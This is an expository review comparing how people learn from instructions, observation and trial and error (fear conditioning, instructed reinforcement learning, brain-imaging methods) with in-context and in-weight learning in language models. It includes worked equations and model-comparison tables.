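# Learning from instructions and learning from examples in the human brain and in language models

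## Being told, watching and trying: the basic concepts

People can learn a rule from instructions or from examples, and neuroscientists have long asked whether these two ways of learning depend on different systems in the brain. Researchers now ask a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a model can pick up a task from a written instruction, a few worked examples, or further training. Comparisons between brains and models are easy to get wrong because researchers in the two fields use several of the same words for different things.

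A person can learn a simple rule, such as pressing the left button when a picture of a house appears, in three ways. In instructed learning, somebody states the rule in words or symbols. In observational learning, the person sees examples of the rule without being told it. In trial-and-error learning, the person presses a button, gets the feedback "correct" or "wrong", and adjusts. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, taught volunteers rules of this kind in all three ways while scanning their brains.

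### What each route supplies

An instruction supplies the whole rule at once, so the learner can acquire it without seeing outcomes or making errors. Psychologists distinguish knowing the rule, called declarative knowledge (knowing that houses go with the left button), from acting on it, called procedural knowledge (pressing left when a house comes up). A person can know a rule and still fail to act on it. For example, some patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, understand an instruction but do not always carry it out. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) discusses this failure under the name "goal neglect".

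Trial and error supplies an outcome, which the learner can compare with an expectation. The difference between the two is the prediction error, and the simplest learning rule moves the expectation a fraction of the way towards what happened:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is the outcome the learner expects from pressing left for a house, r is the outcome received (1 for "correct", 0 for "wrong"), and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 0.5, a is 0.2, and the press is correct. The prediction error is 0.5, so V rises by a fifth of that, 0.1, to 0.6. A second correct press adds only 0.08, because the outcome is now less surprising. The formula has no term for the instruction "press left for houses". A modeller who wants to include instruction has to add its effect separately, for instance by giving V a high starting value or changing how much later outcomes count.

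With a small change, the formula also describes learning by watching another person. In the version in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, r is the outcome the other person received, and the learner has a second learning rate for observed outcomes. If an observer has a V of 0.5 and an observational learning rate of 0.1, seeing someone else win raises V to 0.55.

Often, though, the observer sees only the other person's action. For this case, Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, proposed a separate signal, the action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the other's choice was. If the observer gave the other player a 70% chance of choosing picture A, then a choice of A gives an error of 0.3 and a choice of B an error of 0.7. The error has no sign, because a choice seen without its outcome is neither good nor bad. A larger error shifts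 the observer more strongly towards making the same choice.

Their 21 participants chose repeatedly between two abstract pictures, one of which gave a good outcome 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before choosing, they saw no information about another player, only the player's choice, or both the choice and its outcome. They chose correctly more often with each added piece of information. Participants copied the other player on 66.4% of trials when they saw only choices and on 41.1% when they also saw the outcomes, so they were doing more than imitating. They also saw the outcomes of their own choices in every condition, so no condition tested observation alone.

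Research on category learning uses the word "observational" in another sense. The learner sees an item together with its correct answer (a house with the label "left", say) and learns from that answer, without a second person choosing or winning anything. A demonstration given to a language model, meaning an example of the desired input and output, is much more like this than like watching a fellow player. On its own, a discovery about brain areas that track another person's luck therefore gives little reason to expect anything about demonstrations.

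When a rule covers only one picture, showing and telling are nearly the same. In the instruction trials of Fregni and colleagues, the picture appeared above four drawn buttons, with the correct one in black, and no sentence stated the rule. Someone who sees that display has seen an example and has also received the entire rule. Showing and telling differ once a rule covers more cases than the learner has met. A learner told "left for buildings" knows which button to press for a castle, but one who has only seen a house and a church paired with the left button cannot tell whether the rule is about buildings, large things or things with doors.

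### Brain regions and what scans measure

The lateral prefrontal cortex works with the parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the head, to hold a task's rules and link sights to responses. The review *Rapid instructed task learning* (2013) traces the human ability to perform a new task straight from instructions to circuits centred on the lateral prefrontal cortex. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, receives the chemical messenger dopamine, and its activity often follows prediction errors. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, helps to represent how good an option is likely to be. The amygdala, inside the temporal lobe, is central to learning what is dangerous. The hippocampus, behind the amygdala, supports memory for particular episodes and for relations among things. These descriptions are simplified, because each region takes part in many tasks and its activity alone does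 not show which process is running.

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures nerve cells only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that come a few seconds after the activity itself, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels. A typical voxel in the visual cortex, three millimetres wide, contains something like 40,000 neurons, according to de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

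In brain scans by Burke and colleagues, action prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Errors about the other player's outcome correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which adjoins and partly overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex. The lower part of the striatum became more active when participants' own outcomes were better than expected and, oddly, when the other player's were worse than expected. *Human Dorsal Striatum Encodes Prediction Errors during Observational Learning of Instrumental Actions* places such errors in the upper part of the striatum. Learning by watching and learning by trying may well share a formula whose error term appears in different parts of the brain, or even with the opposite sign.

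Pattern decoding uses the differences among a region's voxels, which averaging over the region discards. The analyst trains a classifier on voxel patterns from part of the scanning session, each labeled with the rule in force at the time, and then tests whether it can identify the rule from the remaining patterns. Accuracy reliably above chance means that the patterns differ between rules. This can work even where single voxels are almost uninformative. In the visual cortex, for example, some voxels respond very slightly more to lines of one orientation than another, and a classifier that combines many of these small differences can identify which orientation a person is looking at.

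The rest of the brain may never use the information that an experimenter can decode. De-Wit and colleagues compare this to a thermostat, where current in the wire carries information about temperature only if the heater responds to it. They add that a failure to decode a distinction does not show that the brain lacks it, since a few scattered neurons could carry it without a detectable change in any voxel. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, point out that differences in the overall strength of a response can also make decoding succeed, giving the illusion of a rich, many-dimensional code.

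Decoding also picks up anything else that differs between conditions. Suppose half the participants respond more slowly under rule A, and the other half more slowly under rule B. In an ordinary group average, the two tendencies roughly cancel. But decoding accuracy doesn't reflect the direction of a difference, so the classifier can succeed in every participant by detecting slowness. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, responded to a data set in which removing reaction-time differences had weakened the decoding of two task rules. In their own data, the same kind of correction made a negligible difference. The effect of the confound therefore varies between experiments, and researchers have to check for it each time.

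Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons of brain activity. In *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, activity patterns in all seven visual regions studied differed between easier and harder versions of one motion task. Trial and error is slower and more error-prone than following an instruction, at least at first, so a scan that compares the two also compares levels of difficulty.

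### Dissociations

Scans show that activity accompanies a task. To find out whether a region contributes to the task, researchers have to interfere with the region or study people in whom an injury has done so, and then look for a change in behaviour. *Methods matter* sets out the standard inference from such cases, which rests on dissociations. Some invented scores, in percentages of correct responses, make it concrete:

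| Group | Rules from instructions | Rules from trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 90 | 90 |
| Patients with damage to region A | 60 | 89 |
| Patients with damage to region B | 88 | 58 |

The first two rows form a single dissociation, in which damage to region A harms instructed learning and spares trial and error. This does not establish that region A serves only instructed learning, because instructed learning could be the more fragile of the two, so that damage anywhere would harm it first. Reisberg, in *Double dissociations*, makes this point about explicit memory (conscious recollection) and implicit memory (the effects of past experience without recollection). The trial-and-error task may also be less sensitive to impairment. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* raises this concern about unequal sensitivity for experiments that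 stimulate the brain through the skull.

The case for separating two kinds of learning can depend heavily on evidence that a disease spares one of them. *Dissociation between Active and Observational Learning from Positive and Negative Feedback* found that unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine in the striatum, did not differ significantly from healthy people when they learned from outcomes that they only watched. The two groups together had about thirty people, and in a sample that small the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal ability.

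The third row of the table completes a double dissociation, which rules out the fragility explanation. If instructed learning were just more fragile than learning by trial and error, damage to region B could hardly leave it at 88 while reducing trial-and-error learning to 58.

A double dissociation proves more than a single one because it rules out any explanation in which both scores depend on one quantity and rise whenever it rises. Suppose that quantity were general alertness. Patients with damage to region B do better on instructions than patients with damage to region A, so they would have to be more alert. They would then do at least as well at trial and error, but they actually do worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof.

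The proof depends on the assumption that both scores move in the same direction. Without it, a single quantity could explain both scores. For example, more cautious people might follow instructions better and explore less. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that one process can produce double as well as single dissociations. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, challenged the inference from double dissociations to separate mechanisms with a case in which two tasks rely on almost completely overlapping mechanisms.

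This objection applies to rules learned from instructions and rules learned by trial and error. Damage to language comprehension would impair the first kind of learning, and damage to whatever registers feedback would impair the second, even if both kinds of rule were stored in the same place and guided action through the same circuits. "Separate mechanisms" can mean separate ways of acquiring rules or separate places to store them, and the table is consistent with either.

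Unequal tasks can also produce a dissociation that looks like a difference in mechanism. In some experiments, delaying feedback impaired the learning of categories that depend on two features but not the learning of a one-feature rule. Supporters of a two-system theory took this as evidence for separate implicit and explicit systems. The difference disappeared when both tasks had two relevant features. But Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* that this comparison also changed the stimuli, so it did not establish the cause either.

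### How a language model learns

A language model is a large network of arithmetic operations that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust the weights in small steps to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

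If the model gave "left" a probability of 0.3 and "left" came next, training pushes the score for "left" up in proportion to 1 − 0.3 and pushes the score for every other token down in proportion to that token's probability. It does this by passing the correction back through the network and adjusting the weights. The correction is a prediction error, but it involves no reward. The text supplies the right answer, much as a label does in category learning.

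Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected body of data, often demonstrations of how an assistant should reply. Some developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning, the nearest counterpart to trial and error, in which the model produces an answer and the training process adjusts its weights based on that answer's score.

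All of these are in-weight learning, and the changes persist in every later conversation. In-context learning does not change the weights. A user puts an instruction or a few demonstrations into the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the output follows them. The effect does not carry over to a new conversation without that prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and two parts of a transformer, the residual stream and the attention heads, matter for experiments on mechanism. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads in the layers move information from one token's position to another's.

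Suppose a prompt reads "house: left, tree: right, house:". At the final colon, an attention head can attend mostly to the earlier "left", using information from heads in lower layers about which word followed which. It then adds a vector to the residual stream that makes "left" the likely next word, so the model has used an example without any change to its parameters.

Researchers can intervene in a language model far more easily than in a brain. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies the logic of brain lesions to an artificial network. In language models, researchers can switch off a single head, or add a function vector, which is computed from a few heads and makes the model perform a task. The results can be misread in the same ways as results from brains. A classifier may decode a rule from the residual stream even though the later layers don't use it. Switching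 off a head may impair performance with instructions more than with demonstrations only because the instructions were already harder to follow.

The parallel with people is loose because transformers have a sharp boundary between the prompt and the weights, and brains may not. Verbruggen and colleagues describe a proposal that the brain holds a task rule through changes in the connections between neurons rather than through sustained firing. If so, an instruction heard a moment ago is already stored in something like the brain's weights.

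The other difference is that, in training, a stated rule changes the model through the same token-by-token correction as a worked example does. Experiments on models can therefore vary both the text's content (a rule or examples of it) and where the text goes (into the prompt or into the weights), while most human experiments vary something closer to the content.

### Two questions

A double dissociation inside a model would be good support for the claim that the human evidence predicts separate mechanisms in language models. Removing some components would impair the use of instructions but not demonstrations, removing others would do the reverse, and the difference would remain when the tasks were equally hard. The human findings would also have to predict that division in advance. Almost any two tasks differ somewhere in a large network, so a difference found first and compared to the brain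 afterwards would be weak evidence.

The second question is whether the human evidence predicts how each kind of learning fails to generalize in a model. People can know a rule and not act on it, and they can draw the wrong rule from correct examples. A model would fail in matching ways if it recited a rule without following it, or if it extended demonstrations in an unintended way to situations unlike those in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. This question can have a different answer from the first, because two learners with nothing in common inside may still make the same mistake about the castle when the examples of the house and the church leave the same point undecided for both.

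## Fear learned from a shock, from watching and from a warning

Fear is convenient for comparing the routes because a person can learn the same fact, that a certain picture comes before an electric shock, by any of them. An experimenter can deliver the shock, show the person somebody else receiving it, or tell the person that it will follow the picture. Researchers usually measure learning by the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with slight sweating. This response indicates bodily arousal and does not require the person to press a button or say anything.

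Fear conditioning is learning from the shock itself. The learner feels the outcome, as in trial and error, but makes no choice. The basic prediction-error rule still applies if r is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock.

### Visible and masked faces

In *Learned fear of "unseen" faces*, Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared the three ways of learning fear using photographs of angry faces. One group received mild shocks with a particular face. A second group watched a video of another person reacting to shocks that came with the face, and expected to go through a similar procedure afterwards. The experimenters told a third group to expect one to three shocks with the face. The second and third groups received no shocks.

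In the test, the face appeared either in plain view or masked. A masked picture appears for a few hundredths of a second and another picture immediately replaces it, so most people do not notice the first. Phelps and Banaji, in *Animal Models of Human Attitudes*, report that the visible face raised skin conductance to similar levels in all three groups. The masked face raised it in people who had felt or watched the shocks, but not in people who had only heard the warning.

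One explanation is that a warning works only if the person recognizes the face the experimenter meant, and masking prevents that. The other two groups had seen the face and a shock together, so seeing the face may have been enough to set off the response even without recognition. On this account, learning by watching works like learning from first-hand experience rather than from instruction. Phelps and Banaji also describe a scanning experiment in which the amygdala became active both when people watched someone else get shocked and when they expected a shock themselves.

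The result is a single dissociation, so it doesn't rule out the fragility explanation. The similar responses to visible faces are evidence against the idea that the warning was simply a weaker lesson, but two memories that produce equal responses to a clear picture can still produce unequal responses to a faint one.

### Is there fear learning without awareness?

The masked test is informative only if people failed to see the faces. An earlier set of experiments, *Pavlovian Conditioning to Social Stimuli*, found a result similar to that in the conditioned group. People were first shown many faces, and a shock followed one visible angry face. When that face was shown again masked, people did not rate it as familiar, but their skin responded more to it than to faces that had never come with a shock. According to *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, some later masked experiments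 found bodily responses and others did not, and critics of the brain-imaging studies argue that the experimenters did not check carefully enough whether participants could see the pictures.

Some researchers claim that people can learn a fear without noticing what predicts the shock. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, collected 41 studies of this claim. In 25 of them, the researchers had concluded that it was true, at least under some conditions. The samples were small, with a median of 18 unaware participants. In the 30 studies that reported enough data to calculate an effect, unaware participants responded more to the threatening stimulus than to the safe one, by an average of 0.49 standard deviations.

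The effect is respectable in size, but Mertens and Engelhard found problems with the methods of most of the studies. They judged that 20 of the 41 had measured awareness poorly, 17 had weak masking and 38 had not controlled for the order of trials. Experimenters usually avoid long runs of the same kind of trial, so a shock becomes more likely after a safe trial, and a participant can start to sweat at the right moment without having identified the picture. Studies with better methods were less likely to report learning without awareness.

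There were also signs that negative results had gone unpublished. A standard correction added an estimated ten missing studies and lowered the average effect to 0.33. The p-values cast more doubt on the effect. A real effect should produce many very small p-values, but of 20 significant results, 11 fell between 0.025 and 0.05 and only 9 below 0.025. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there is "no convincing evidence" for fear conditioning without awareness, even though they had used the measure that each study's authors considered most sensitive, which should have favoured the effect.

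Mertens and Engelhard's conclusion does not directly cover Olsson and Phelps, because they excluded studies whose participants learned in full awareness and were shown the masked faces only afterwards. The worry about poor masking still applies, though, because if some participants glimpsed the faces, the experiment did not test unconscious responding.

The warned group offers a partial answer, because anyone who glimpsed the face could have applied the warning, so imperfect masking should have helped this group too. But the argument needs a direct statistical comparison between the groups, since a significant response in one and a nonsignificant response in another can differ by very little. It also depends on a glimpse being as useful after a warning as after a series of shocks, which may not be true.

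More recent work has not settled the matter. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, did not use masking. Each of their 81 participants heard a word for an animal or a piece of clothing, felt a vibration on one hand, and then heard a sound. At first, each kind of word always went with the same hand. Later, half the trials broke this pattern, and a loud noise followed each time. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had noticed the rule and 31 had not. Only those who had noticed it showed a larger slow brain potential before the noise, a sign that they expected it.

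The experiment was preregistered and had a much larger unaware group than usual, but its rule was an odd choice for testing simple association. The noise was equally likely after either kind of word and after a vibration on either hand, so a learner who kept a separate expectation for each word category and each hand could not have learned to predict it. The experiment also recorded cortical activity, whereas the usual claim about unaware fear concerns the amygdala.

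Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people can learn to fear images they do not consciously see, if the images contain coarse, blurry information. With visible images, either coarse or fine detail was enough. In *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms*, participants who could not state the rule still distinguished threat from safety, though less well than those who could. According to the paper, these participants may have learned implicitly or just had trouble putting the rule into words.

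On balance, the evidence that people can acquire fear without awareness is weak, and the masked-face result is too uncertain to support a theory of separate systems by itself. Researchers can compare warnings with experience in other ways, without hiding anything from the participant.

### Knowing about the shock without reacting to it

SP, a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, saw a blue square paired several times with a mild shock to the wrist. Healthy people begin to respond to the square after a few such pairings. SP's skin responded normally to the shock but never to the square. Phelps and Banaji report that she had understood that the square and the shock went together, and when the experimenters showed her the data, she said, "I knew it was going to happen."

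Patients with damage to the hippocampus and an intact amygdala show the opposite pattern. Bechara and colleagues (1995) found that these patients developed a normal skin response but could not report what had happened in the experiment. Together, the two kinds of patient show a double dissociation between knowing that a stimulus predicts a shock and reacting to it with the body, so the results cannot be explained by one ability being more fragile than the other.

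This double dissociation is between two results of the same experience, so it does not show that learning from a shock and learning from a warning are separate. Showing that would require one group of patients who respond to the square after shocks but not after a warning they understood and remembered, and another group who do the reverse. The patients would have to remember the warning, since a patient with hippocampal damage might fail to respond only because they had forgotten it.

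The evidence from warnings makes such a division less likely, at least in the amygdala. Phelps and Banaji describe an experiment in which healthy people were told that a blue square might bring a shock, but none ever came. The left amygdala became more active when the square appeared, and people with a stronger amygdala response also had a stronger skin response. In a companion study by Funayama and colleagues (2001), patients with amygdala damage could say that the square meant a possible shock, but seeing the square did not strengthen their startle reflex, as a threat normally does. The amygdala therefore seems to contribute to the bodily expression of fear whether the fear came from a shock or from words.

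### Announcing that the rule has changed

When people are warned about an unfamiliar square, they have no experience of it that could contradict the warning. The review *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains how experimenters can put words and experience in conflict to find out whether they affect the same process. People first learn that one stimulus is dangerous and another safe, and are then told that the two have swapped. A response that swaps immediately is sensitive to instruction, while one that continues to reflect the old arrangement depends on experience alone.

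Atlas, Doll and colleagues used this method in a brain scanner in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Participants saw two angry male faces, one of which came with a mild shock about a third of the time. The faces swapped roles every 20 trials, three times in all. The researchers told an instructed group at the start which face was dangerous and notified them at each reversal. They told an uninstructed group only to attend to the relation between the pictures and the shocks. The final sample was 68 people, but the main analyses used the 20 in each group whose skin responses differed between the faces before the first reversal.

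After each notice, both faces appeared at least twice without a shock, so any change during those trials had to come from the words. The instructed group's skin responses reversed immediately.

The ordinary learning rule cannot produce such a jump, so Atlas and colleagues added one step at the moment of instruction, in which the two faces partly or wholly exchange their expected values:

V(A) becomes ρV(B) + (1 − ρ)V(A)

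V(B) becomes ρV(A) + (1 − ρ)V(B)

The values on the right are those from before the notice. If ρ is 0, the notice has no effect and the ordinary rule continues. If ρ is 1, the faces swap values completely. The best-fitting ρ for the instructed group was 0.943. At that value, a notice would change expectations of 0.75 for face A and 0.25 for face B to about 0.28 and 0.72. The uninstructed group saw only a cross on the screen at that point, and its best-fitting ρ was 0, as expected.

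Experience changed expectations far more slowly. The uninstructed group's learning rate was 0.042, so a shock after a face with an expected value of 0.25 would raise it only to about 0.28. The instructed participants varied a good deal. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, the average ρ was 0.69, so the instructions only partly changed some people's expectations.

The researchers then calculated two series of expectations for the instructed group. One reset at each notice. The other did not reset and came from the model of the uninstructed group, which they could use because both groups had gone through the same sequences of trials. Activity in the amygdala better matched the series that did not reset, while activity in parts of the striatum matched the series that did. Immediately after each notice, responses in the lower striatum and the orbitofrontal region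 reversed, while a cluster in the right amygdala kept responding more to the face that had previously been dangerous.

These effects were not large. Atlas and colleagues call the direct comparison "somewhat weak" among the 20 learners. The striatum's preference for the instructed series disappeared when they averaged over the whole region, and the orbitofrontal preference emerged only when they included all 30 instructed participants. The persistent response in the amygdala was not significant across the whole amygdala either, but it was strongest in the people whose skin responses the instructions had affected least, which supports the finding. The comparison was also within the same people doing the same task, so a difference in difficulty between groups cannot explain it.

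Skin conductance changed with the instructions even though the amygdala's response did not. Atlas and colleagues suggest that arousal from explicit knowledge can bypass the amygdala. The patients who understood a warning but did not startle more strongly seem to be evidence against this, although startle and skin conductance are different measures. Atlas and colleagues propose that the amygdala may respond more to a verbal threat when no real shocks occur. That would reconcile the findings, but their experiment did not test it. Their choice of faces may also matter, since earlier work had found responses to angry faces unusually resistant to verbal instruction.

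### What the reviewers doubted

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments with the paper. The reviewers were enthusiastic, and one called the study "brilliant" but was confused by its strong claims about dissociation. In the uninstructed group, the amygdala, the striatum and the orbitofrontal region had all tracked experience, so the reviewer suggested that the prefrontal regions might take part in ordinary learning and that instructions might adjust their activity.

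Atlas and colleagues largely accepted this. They replied that they had not found any region that learns only from instruction, and that they were claiming a single dissociation between regions that update with instructions and one that does not. This is a much smaller claim than two separate learning systems. It is consistent with both kinds of learning sharing most of their mechanisms, only some of which instructions can influence.

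The new model also raised doubts because it used only expected value. Previous studies, some by the same researchers, had linked the amygdala to associability, a running measure of how surprising recent outcomes have been, which sets how fast a person learns. The striatum had seemed to follow prediction errors. The researchers answered that they had also fitted a model with these quantities and found the same division, but had left it out for simplicity.

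If the amygdala tracks how reliable outcomes have been, it is less surprising that the notices did not affect its response, because being told which face is now dangerous adds nothing to a person's record of surprising outcomes. The paper's discussion raises this possibility. Instructions would then fail to change the amygdala's response because of what it computes, and there would be no need to assume that it is a primitive alarm that reasoning cannot influence.

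### From shocks to pain

The same laboratory later applied the design to pain. Atlas, Dildine and colleagues (2022), in *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, taught 40 volunteers that one tone preceded mild heat on the forearm and another preceded heat close to the most they could tolerate. On test trials, both tones preceded the same medium heat, so any difference in pain ratings had to come from expectation. As before, the tones swapped meanings three times, and only half the volunteers were told about the swaps.

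Pain ratings followed the current meaning of the tones in both groups, but for different reasons. In the model that best explained the instructed group's ratings, expectations changed only through the instructions, whereas the uninstructed group learned from prediction errors.

The amygdala result differed from the earlier one. Amygdala activity did not track expected pain in either group, but with both groups combined, it rose with the size of the surprise, whether the heat was more or less painful than expected. This fits the associability account better than the idea that the amygdala stores a forecast of harm. The response most resistant to change was now in the rostroventral medulla, a part of the brainstem, where activity reflected the first meaning of the tones throughout the task, despite the notices and the new experience.

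Atlas and colleagues describe an earlier placebo experiment that gives a clearer example of a learned response that instructions did not change. For several days, participants received drugs that relieved pain, improved movement in Parkinson's disease, or altered hormone levels. The experimenters then told them that the next drug would do the opposite, and gave everyone a placebo. Pain and movement changed in the direction participants had been told to expect, but hormone levels still changed as they had with the real drugs. Other experiments suggest that the amount of training also matters, since instructions reversed placebo pain relief only after brief conditioning.

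### A prediction for language models

In a language model, training on examples is the closest counterpart to a history of shocks, and a sentence in the prompt is the closest to an announced reversal. If the results of the fear experiments carry over to models, some trained responses will not change when the prompt announces a reversal. A researcher could test this by training a model to answer "left" for one set of words and "right" for another, stating in the prompt that the two have swapped, and checking its answers before giving it any new examples. A model that swapped its answers completely would have a ρ of 1.

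The model's answers might change while something inside it does not. This would more closely match Atlas and colleagues' first experiment, in which skin responses changed after the notice but amygdala responses did not. A classifier might still find the old rule in the residual stream, but that would not show that the model was using it. The hormone result supports the bolder prediction that some of the model's outputs will also stay as they were after training.

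The weak form of the prediction is almost too easy to confirm, because a heavily trained response may resist one contrary sentence in any system that learns slowly, whether or not it has a part that resembles an amygdala. A successful prediction could be credited to the brain evidence only if the kind of response mattered as well as the amount of training. The prompt would have to reverse one response but not another that was trained equally well and was equally easy to produce.

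## False advice and learning from reward

Atlas and colleagues told people truthfully which face was dangerous. Other experimenters have told people something false and then let them collect evidence against it, to find out how long the false statement keeps influencing them.

Behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how payoffs shape action, approached this question by studying instructions that had become outdated. Suppose pressing a button slowly earns points, and the experimenter later changes the payoffs to favour fast pressing without telling the participants. People who learned to press slowly from the payoffs tend to speed up. People who were initially told to press slowly often keep doing so and earn less. This may be partly because someone who never presses fast never finds out that it now earns more points. The effect has limits, since in some gambling experiments people largely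 ignored a description of the odds once they could see the outcomes for themselves.

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, studied the question with a task that depends on dopamine in the striatum. Participants chose between symbols with different probabilities of reward. The experimenters had falsely told them that a particular symbol was the most likely, or the least likely, to be rewarded. This advice continued to influence their choices despite experience to the contrary. Anyone who follows false praise in this task soon sees evidence against it, because the praised symbol usually loses.

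### The task and its results

In later versions of the task, participants see Japanese characters in fixed pairs. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which the experimenters told participants that one character was best, though it was rewarded 30% of the time and its partner 80%. Participants had to pick out the recommended character before they could start. Another pair had the same reward rates but came with no advice, so it served as a comparison. After training, participants took a test with new combinations of the characters and no feedback.

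Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed data from 103 people. They introduced a symbol called D with the words "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." D was actually the worse symbol in its pair, and exactly as bad as F, the worse symbol in the comparison pair. Over 240 training trials, a typical participant chose the better symbol about 43% of the time in the pair with the false advice and about 66% of the time in the comparison pair (both figures follow from their regression coefficients). Participants slowly moved away from the advice over successive blocks of trials.

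The bias persisted in the test. When D appeared with a symbol that had been rewarded more often, a typical participant avoided D only about 53% of the time, against 79% for F. When D and F appeared together, the odds of choosing D were almost five to one, even though an unbiased learner would, if anything, have ranked D lower. People had chosen D more often than F in training, so they had seen more of its losses.

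### Overriding a value or distorting it

Doll and colleagues built two neural network simulations of how this could happen. In both, the striatum learns from outcomes while the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus hold the statement. In the override account, the striatum learns correctly that D is bad, but the prefrontal cortex outweighs it when the person chooses. In the distortion account, the statement changes what the striatum learns by amplifying the effect of outcomes consistent with it and reducing the effect of inconsistent ones. Doll and colleagues called this a confirmation bias. Both simulations reproduced the main behaviour.

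The difference is easier to see in equations. Let C be D's better partner. An override model uses the ordinary learning rule for D:

V(D) becomes V(D) + a(r − V(D))

The advice enters only at the choice, as a fixed bonus b added to D's value:

Probability of choosing D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(D) + b − V(C)) / T))

The temperature T sets how random the choices are. When T is small, the person almost always chooses the option with the higher total. This override model comes from Tardiff and colleagues.

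The distortion model has no bonus. It has two extra numbers, g and h, both at least 1, which change the learning rate whenever the person chooses D:

After a win, V(D) becomes V(D) + g·a(1 − V(D))

After a loss, V(D) becomes V(D) + (a/h)(0 − V(D))

Suppose someone chooses D four times and gets a loss, a win and two more losses. Let V(D) start at 0.5, with a = 0.2, b = 0.21 and g = h = 2. (The published models allow different basic learning rates for wins and losses, but one is enough here.) In the distortion model, the learning rate is then 0.4 for a win and 0.1 for a loss.

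| Trial | Outcome | Override: learned V(D) | Override: V(D) + b at choice | Distortion: learned V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Loss | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Win | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Loss | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Loss | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The person has not yet tried C, so V(C) is still 0.5. With T at 0.2, both models give a 55% chance of choosing D next. Without any advice, the chance would be 30%. I chose b so that the models would agree after the fourth trial, but in general we can't tell from a biased choice alone which kind of bias produced it.

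The models come apart if the experimenter admits that the advice was false and the person believes it. In the override model the bonus disappears, and the chance of choosing D falls to 30% at once. In the distortion model it stays at 55% until new outcomes bring the value down. Practice has different effects too. If D pays off with probability p and the person keeps choosing it, the ordinary rule brings V(D) to p on average, whereas the distorted rule brings it to

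pgh / (pgh + 1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and g and h at 2, this is 0.63. More experience with D would never correct the error.

### Which account fits better

Doll and colleagues fitted several models to their participants' choices, and the best-fitting one gave limited support for distortion. According to Tardiff and colleagues, the distortion model best fit the test choices in this experiment and in a follow-up, but a model in which the advice had no effect best fit the training choices, even though the advice clearly had one.

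The override model was also an awkward choice for those comparisons. Tardiff and colleagues objected that it compares D with chance, when people in the test have to compare D with another symbol. The model describes a person who estimates D's value correctly but gives it up only when confident that it wins less than half the time. Before choosing, the person adds some multiple of the estimate's standard deviation to the estimate and compares the total with 0.5. Suppose the multiple is 2, leaving aside the forgetting that the model also includes. After 3 wins in 10 trials, the estimate is about 0.33 and its standard deviation 0.13, so the total is 0.59 and the person stays with D. After 12 wins in 40, the total is about 0.45 and the person switches.

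Their fixed-bonus model did better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of advice | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Distorted learning | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Override, confidence-based | 27,630 | 10,321 |
| Override, fixed bonus | 27,392 | 9,433 |

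The fixed-bonus model scores better than the distortion model by 234 points in training and 322 in the test. However, 206 points of each gap are a penalty for the distortion model's extra parameter for each of the 103 people. Without that penalty, the gaps would be 28 and 116. The two models therefore fit the training choices almost equally well, and a distortion model with a single parameter for both of its effects might have scored nearly as well as the fixed bonus. The fixed bonus's advantage in the test is firmer, which is surprising because researchers had designed the test as a fairly pure measure of what the striatum had learned.

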